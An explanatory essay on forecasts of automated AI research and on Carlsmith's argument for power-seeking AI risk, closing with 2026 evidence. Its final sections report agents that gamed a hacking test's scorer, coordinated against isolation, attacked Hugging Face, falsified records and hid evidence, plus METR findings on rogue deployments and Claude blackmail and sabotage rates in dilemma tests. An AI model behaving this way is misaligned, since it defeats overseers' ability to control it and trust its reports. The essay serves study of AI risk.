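In May, before the report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* explains that Clark relied mainly on benchmark trends. So extrapolating public data had already led to fairly early dates without METR's inside view.

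In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave fully automated AI research a 15% chance by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) raises this to a little under 30%, because AI was far better than Greenblatt expected at huge programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt has also argued against very early dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

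### Who still expects it to take longer?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave this estimate in late November, after METR's report, in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. In such a singularity, AI systems use a fixed supply of chips and real-world data more and more efficiently, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil gives this scenario a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence does not justify more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He expects the automation of AI research to speed up progress so much that present weaknesses, such as the amount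 of data AI needs to learn, soon disappear.

Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speedup, or 4.3 doublings of the normal pace. If METR is right, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than one doubling. Erdil can accept this estimate and still point out that nobody has observed most of the acceleration Kokotajlo predicts. Kokotajlo can reply that this is what we should expect to see at the start of such a process. The next doubling or two should be much more informative than the first.

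Patel reports that even Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If that AI would also bring full automation, the probability of full automation rises by almost 10 percentage points a year until 2029, then by fewer than 3 points a year to reach 50% in 2040. The yearly risk on this forecast is therefore highest in the next two years, even though the median is 14 years away. Patel and Erdil both thought a 20% chance was enough to call for a serious plan.

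Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind, so access to a company's internal results does not seem to settle the question.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, was published on November 10, the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They argue that people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes the world, so a SAR in 2027 would not refute them. They are often counted among those with long timelines, but their disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about what would happen after a SAR rather than when it would arrive.

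### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the main forecasts and the month each was made. Those made before November 2026 predate METR's report on Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | Several extrapolations and judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown | Several extrapolations and judgment |
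| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | Model and judgment |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown | Judgment |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgment |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Not stated |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Analogy with mathematics |
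| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Doubts about software feedback |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years | Not stated |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 | Model, adjusted |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 | Model, adjusted |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains its successor alone | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Benchmark trends |
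| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 | Performance on large coding tasks |

### What do larger groups expect?

The people in the table chose to publish forecasts, and most of them think about AI for a living. Broader samples of people give later dates, but those forecasts are also older.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts put the chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 at a little under one in four, on average. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the median date for a general AI system was around 2031 at the end of 2024. The Metaculus question also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car, which none of the AI Futures Project's research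 milestones require. Other questions on the site are easier, and the AI Futures Project notes that one about machines matching human intelligence could resolve before a TED-AI exists.

The largest sample comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which 2,778 people answered. They asked some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could do every job better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2116.

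Jobs consist of tasks, so the date when machines can do every job should be no later than the date when they can do every task. Respondents were told to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, so slow adoption should not explain the later dates for jobs. One plausible explanation is that respondents to the occupation version first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation harder to imagine than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

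News about AI had a much smaller effect than the wording of the question. In the 2022 survey, the question about tasks gave a median of 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released over the following year, and the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That shift is less than a fifth of the difference between the two wordings. It would be a mistake to quote either 2047 or 2116 as the date AI researchers expect.

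All these samples predate METR's report, and the researcher survey is now three years old. They show what a wider group thought before the evidence of 2026, but not whether its views have changed since.

### Where does the spread come from?

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's median was in 2032 for the Automated Coder and in 2035 for a TED-AI. Kokotajlo's medians for the same two milestones were about a year apart. Comparing Lifland's date for one milestone with Kokotajlo's date for the other would make their disagreement look years larger or smaller than it is.

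The choice of measure matters about as much. Redwood Research reports Greenblatt's estimate that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on large, easily checked programming tasks than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies than on METR's suite. The two horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or 5.3 to 5.9 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, extrapolating from each kind of task to the same threshold gives dates about two years apart. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on the easily checked tasks to be only about four times as long as on METR's, which helps to explain why the forecast in April moved so much.

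Most of the real disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the strength of feedback. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that AI would surpass all human experts before 2029 with 90% probability if a software-only singularity happens, and with 5% probability if it doesn't. Kokotajlo might give the singularity a 60% chance and Erdil 15%. That difference alone would make their overall probabilities 56% and 18%, close to the "higher than 50%" and "around 20%" that Patel attributes to them.

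Forecasters who agree about the technology can still report different probabilities because of how they treat politics. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if companies go as fast as they can. One reports the probability under that condition, as the AI Futures Project now does. The other sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would delay a SAR beyond 2027, and so reports 45%. A reader who doesn't notice that the first forecast is conditional will think that one forecaster expects a SAR in 2027 and the other doesn't. If governments or companies do slow development down, a missed date will also be little evidence about whether the trend behind a conditional forecast was sound.

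Finally, the answer depends on who is asked. The 421 participants in the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 were asked about nearly the same milestone as the researchers who answered the question about tasks in 2023. Half of the participants expected it by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median. A year or so of progress between the surveys explains part of this gap, but people who volunteer to forecast AI are also more likely to expect a lot from it. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, so a broader sample is not necessarily more accurate.

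A similar bias affects the wave of revisions in November, because people who changed their forecasts after reading METR's report had much more reason to write about it than people who kept the same date.

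## Why does a forecast of capability not settle a forecast of catastrophe?

Even if AI reaches the predicted capabilities exactly on the forecast date, a catastrophe also requires that the AI's goals conflict with ours, that someone puts it in a position to act on them, and that people fail to stop it. Capabilities can therefore improve as predicted for years without the disaster that some forecasters expected.

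### Three reasons why nothing might happen

By late 2026 the best AI models could finish tasks about a working week long, and no AI had taken control from humanity. The simplest explanation is that AI has not yet reached the dangerous level. The forecasters who worry most expect the danger to come from superintelligence, or from AI that can do research without people, and they don't think either exists yet. If they are right about the threshold, the lack of a disaster so far is very weak evidence about the risk ahead.

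AI might pass the dangerous level of capability and still cause no disaster, because something else in the forecast was wrong. For example, the AI might be able to take over but have no tendency to try. The forecaster would have predicted the capability trend correctly, but should still lower their estimate of the risk from similar systems.

People might also act on the warning and change the outcome. If they slow AI development, capability timelines will get longer too, as Mowshowitz points out. But some precautions hardly affect the capability trend. Lifland told AXRP that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* delays the leading company by only a few months, and that development otherwise continues much as in the race ending. The two endings would be hard to tell apart on a chart of capabilities, although humanity survives in only one of them.

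AI capabilities can grow exactly as forecast without causing a catastrophe. They may not yet have reached the level at which they could cause one, that level may be higher than forecasters thought, or people may have added safeguards that prevented it. Only the second explanation is a good reason to stop preparing for a catastrophe.

If a company trains its AI not to seek power and then sees no power-seeking, it may be hard to tell whether the training worked or the AI would not have sought power anyway. The company could find out by comparing it with a similar AI that did not have the training, but nobody can run that comparison for a whole civilization.

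### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

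Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and all six concern the period up to 2070. The last column gives the overall probability if that row's premise were certain and the others kept Carlsmith's probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Overall, if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
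| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
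| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

Capability trends bear mainly on the first premise. If they made it certain that such systems were coming, the overall probability would rise from about 5% to about 8%. If it were instead certain either that alignment is hard or that large failures would lead to disempowerment, the probability would rise to nearly 13%. The first premise also goes beyond what METR measures, because a long time horizon on software tasks does not show that an AI understands what it could gain from power.

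Carlsmith gives reasons for doubting each of the later premises. Collections of narrow, specialized systems might do most of the useful work, so companies might not need AI that plans and understands power. Ordinary testing might reveal most problems before deployment. A trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far less severe than the end of human control. He thinks people might contain even serious failures and then respond with recalls, laws or international agreements. After several nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

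Forecasters can be more confident than Carlsmith about capabilities and still see much less risk. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review his report, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
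| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. The product of those three probabilities is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three premises, the product is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, about fifty times higher. So the superforecasters are more optimistic than Carlsmith only about what happens after people have built AI that is both powerful and hard to align.

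Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and thought their record was less well established on long-term questions. He also considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, since it asks how bad it would be for AI systems to run the world. Forecasting skill gives the superforecasters no special authority on that question.

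### What if AI arrives sooner than expected?

The 8% figure is right only if learning when AI will arrive changes nothing else in the estimate. That is probably false if AI arrives soon. When Carlsmith put the probability that alignment is difficult at 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress. Rapid improvement in AI would also cause more general disruption and give people less time to learn from early failures. A lead of a few months would be a bigger advantage, because the leader's AI would be further ahead of everyone else's.

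The table treats the capability premise as certain and varies the three premises that speed seems most likely to affect. Except in the first row, the probabilities are illustrative and not anyone's forecast.

| Effect on the later premises | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 65% | 40% | 8% |
| Moderately likelier | 50% | 75% | 50% | 14% |
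| Much likelier | 60% | 85% | 60% | 23% |
| Less likely | 25% | 50% | 30% | 3% |

Early arrival could therefore matter much more by affecting the later premises than by making capability certain. The last row is for a reader who thinks AI systems so far have been easier to align than people feared in 2021. That reader's total is below Carlsmith's original 5% even if capability is certain.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Certainty about capability would have raised it to only 8%, so he must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise or given more weight to disasters outside the six premises. He has never treated these numbers as precise. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

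### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his chance of winning about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% on prediction markets.

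Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People give each stage the probability it seems to have today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 100% because these feel overconfident.

Estimating each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened can cause a very large error when the stages share a cause. Suppose six premises are each 90% likely if civilization handles new technology badly and 10% likely if it handles it well, and the two cases are equally probable. Each premise then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six come true is 27%. Once the first premise has come true, civilization is probably handling things badly, so the second has an 82% chance and each later one about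 90%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* A forecaster who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about every stage will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ for n stages, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's quick estimates for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. With six premises he got 69%, and he thought the same bias might explain the drop.

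Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. The result depends on whether the forecaster divides the path to disaster or the path to survival into stages.

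Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity might well survive without all three. If alignment is easy, for instance, it might not need 20 years of preparation. He argued that some claims do depend on several separate things being true, and that a good breakdown reflects how many. AI has to be built before it can disempower anyone, and people can reasonably be unsure about each step for different reasons. But he accepted that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than his numbers implied.

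Carlsmith's probabilities also avoid the most basic form of the mistake, because he made each one conditional on the earlier premises. In an appendix, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent with it.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the general method of forecasting in stages. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies egregious. Businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of customers will complete each step toward a purchase, and Kaufman said this works better than guessing the final figure. He admitted that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising stages come true, but he thought two supposed failures, one of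 them his own estimate, were too few to judge the method by.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that the bias is real but limited. Multiplying their median for each premise gives about 0.2%, whereas their direct estimate was 1%. Some of this fivefold difference may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Even 1% is far below Soares's 77%, so the number of premises can't explain most of the disagreement.

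### Could disaster come by another route?

Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI, because it omits cases in which a company deploys a dangerous system by accident or builds one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people use AI against each other or AI causes harm without seeking power.

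Those omissions could be important. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumed that general AI arrives by 2070 and estimated a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The estimate rose to 12% when it included every kind of AI-related catastrophe.

Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that asking whether humanity avoids a catastrophe leads people to underestimate the risk. He thinks it is better to ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Getting through one dangerous year does not end the danger if other companies can build similar AI the next year. A 2% risk each year adds up to about 45% over 30 years.

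Long lists of routes to disaster can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about arguments that add up many ways for something to happen. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, the total is about 5%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, because they are reluctant to go lower, will get about 40%. The routes may also overlap. If all ten depend on the same alignment failure, preventing it closes them all, and adding their probabilities counts the same risk several times.

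These objections make Carlsmith's 5% look more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI, but they do not provide a new estimate. Any new estimate would still depend on the later premises of his argument, which the capability trend does not measure.

### What does an on-schedule curve tell us about the risk?

Bayes' rule describes how much an observation should change someone's view of a theory:

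odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the observation if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that advanced AI will take control from humanity unless people do much more to prevent it. Time horizons then stay on trend for another year. If people who believe this theory and people who reject it had both given this outcome an 80% chance, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. The same would be true if both had given it a 30% chance. An accurate prediction supports a theory only if people who reject the theory thought the outcome was less likely than its believers did.

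Some skeptics expected AI to stall. If those who reject the theory had given the trend only a 60% chance of continuing, the reader should raise their probability for the theory from 20% to 25%. But this argument doesn't work against skeptics who already expected rapid progress, such as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

The capability trend can still change a forecast of when the risk will arrive. The table compares a forecaster who gives an 8% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists with one who gives 0.2%. New data raise both forecasters' probability that advanced AI will exist by 2030 from 10% to 60%. For simplicity, the table assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after advanced AI arrives.

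| Chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists | Risk by 2030, before the new data | Risk by 2030, after |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

Both forecasters' estimates of the near-term risk are now six times higher, but they still differ by a factor of 40. The worried forecaster has a much stronger reason to act quickly, but no new argument to persuade the other.

The 8% itself should rise, however, if AI arrives faster than expected and the forecaster thinks speed makes the later premises more likely. It might rise to the 14% or 23% in the earlier illustration. Someone who doubts that speed matters so much would not change their figure, so the same data could widen the disagreement.

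Evidence about the later premises can change a reader's confidence in the theory more. Suppose believers in the theory give a 60% probability that a certain generation of AI will try to avoid being shut down in realistic tests, and everyone else gives 15%. If this happens, the odds that the theory is true would rise fourfold, and a reader who started at 20% would move to 50%. If it doesn't, that reader would drop to about 11%.

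### Does the lack of a catastrophe so far show that AI is safe?

The same rule applies to the absence of a catastrophe. If the danger begins only with superintelligence, even a believer would have given perhaps a 99% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026, and skeptics nearly 100%. Reaching that date without a catastrophe therefore lowers the reader's probability that the believer is right only from 20% to 19.8%.

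A theory that predicted danger earlier should lose more credibility. If it had given AI agents like today's a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe by now, the probability that it is true should fall from 20% to 7%. Judging a failed warning therefore requires checking the date it gave and the systems it covered. Christiano recently warned that the risk of a takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Even that warning will be hard to test by waiting, because a year without a takeover would lower the 20% to only about 18%.

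Years without a disaster become better evidence once AI has passed the dangerous level. If a theory gives a 20% risk of disaster in each year after that, three safe years have a 51% chance if the theory is true, and a reader who gave the theory a 20% chance of being true would lower that to 11%. But people would have to know that AI had passed that level and how long the theory expects the danger to stay hidden. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AIs wait until 2030 to kill people, more than two years after superintelligence arrives. Carlsmith thinks that AI with harmful long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, because openly seeking power would risk detection and correction.

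Some theories of catastrophe are hard to disprove by waiting, because a period without incidents is consistent with hidden danger. This is a weakness of those theories as well as a reason for caution. Such a period is at least as consistent with AI being safe, so nobody should count it as a sign of danger.

Smaller disasters are better evidence about the risk of catastrophe in some versions of the argument than in others. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to contain, before any far more damaging one. Soares expects few, because he thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. If AI became far more capable without any warning shots, that would be evidence against Carlsmith's gradual version. It would do little to decide between Soares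 and someone who thinks there is no danger, since neither would be surprised.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what warning shots would achieve. Soares calls the COVID-19 pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risks and predicts that the world will not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but replies that much smaller nuclear accidents led to strong reactions.

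### What divides worried forecasters from skeptics?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Participants read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute published its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in March 2024.

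| Median forecast | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 40% | 30% |

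The worried group and the skeptics gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100, but their probabilities that it would cause a catastrophe by then differed more than a hundredfold. Dividing each group's final risk by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough risk of catastrophe, if powerful AI is built, of 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Even if both groups were certain that powerful AI would be built, their forecasts of catastrophe would therefore differ by almost as much.

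Misunderstanding does not seem to explain it, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to get far beyond people in all relevant fields
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
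- how well society will respond to the dangers

The disagreement is still partly about capability, because AI could be better than people in most fields without being far beyond them in all. Some skeptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. This may help explain why they expected powerful AI by 2100 but gave a median date of 2450 for AI replacing people as the main force in the world. The institute considers that gap a question for further research.

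The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were poor candidates. A better one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said that demonstrations of such abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments, while the worried group would be reassured if years of further progress did not produce them. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 percentage points, or 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups.

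The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Their starting assumptions also differed. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried participants also trusted arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did. One commenter on the institute's post noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics left this point out of their summary of that position, though Soares made the same point about Carlsmith's report.

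The study can't show how common either view is, because it had only 22 participants and the organizers chose them because they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but the forecasts date from 2023, before METR had published its first time horizons. Some participants may since have changed their minds about when powerful AI will arrive, but given the reasons they stated, that alone should not have changed most of what they disagreed about.

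## What does the evidence say about the steps from capability to catastrophe?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, worried forecasters and skeptics agreed about capability but disagreed about what would follow. At the time, they relied mostly on arguments. Events in 2026 provide more direct evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, whether capability turns into real-world power, and whether people respond in time. These questions roughly match the later premises in Carlsmith's argument.

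### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13. In that week, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

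Unintended flaws in the test made the tasks impossible for most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

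OpenAI wanted the agents to show how well they could hack within the rules, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. That goal was unintended, but modest compared with wanting to take over. The agents falsified records to fool the scorer, but Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The goal was modest, but that is only partly reassuring. Agents pursued it by seeking allies, access to other computers and ways to hide evidence, which would also be useful to an AI with a more dangerous goal. We would expect this pattern if Carlsmith's argument is correct. Falsified records can also mislead human investigators, whether or not the agent had people in mind when it falsified them.

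The agents also made mistakes. They worked hard to defeat a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. One agent accidentally impersonated another. Another announced a plan and gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a forbidden message board. A test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Once one agent has set up the board, others that would never have set one up can join it. Testing agents a few at a time could therefore miss this kind of behavior almost entirely.

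Greenblatt reports that an internal model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, was the main one involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. This suggests that the problem was concentrated in one model, though the 5% is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran on each model. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model.

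The three outside researchers who conducted the investigation spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had been using forbidden message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13, but the investigation covered neither.

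### What METR found at four companies

METR had published a broader assessment, its first *Frontier Risk Report*, two months before the attack. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

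METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't quite meet METR's definition, because OpenAI had launched the agents. But hundreds of the agents ran joint projects for days without permission, which is a larger scale than "very small" suggests. The *AI 2027 Tracker* had already found in April that safety problems were arriving ahead of the scenario's schedule.

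METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. If an agent did so when its task gave it no reason to, that would be the clearest sign that AI systems are developing the goals some forecasters fear.

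The Decoder lists questions that METR wants independent investigators to answer after incidents like this one, including whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. If developers could trace the behavior to specific training, change that training and see the behavior disappear even in unfamiliar situations, it would look like an ordinary defect. If it kept returning in new forms, the worried forecasters would be more likely to be right.

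### When does alignment training carry over?

Developers can't train an AI on every situation it will meet, so its training has to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested when training carries over. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

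| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and discusses its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last kind of training needed only 1/28 as much data as the one above it, although it resembled the test much less. In this training, the user faced the dilemma, and the AI only had to give good advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate of misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

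The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on separate audits. This can leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

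Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. Given tools and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about AI from the internet, including science fiction. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

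Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found another way to influence what carries over. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing the rules a model should follow. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Developers can use this to shape a model's values, but it also means that good behavior in alignment training does not by itself establish which values a model has learned.

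AI may be able to do some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Rising capability could therefore make alignment easier as well as more urgent. But all ten problems already had benchmarks, and the most worrying failures may be ones nobody yet knows how to measure.

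In December, Lindsey, who works at the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which a few kinds of training carried over and others didn't. The May experiments also used older models and a small set of dilemmas.

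Good behavior in today's models also doesn't show that more capable models will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), evhub judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

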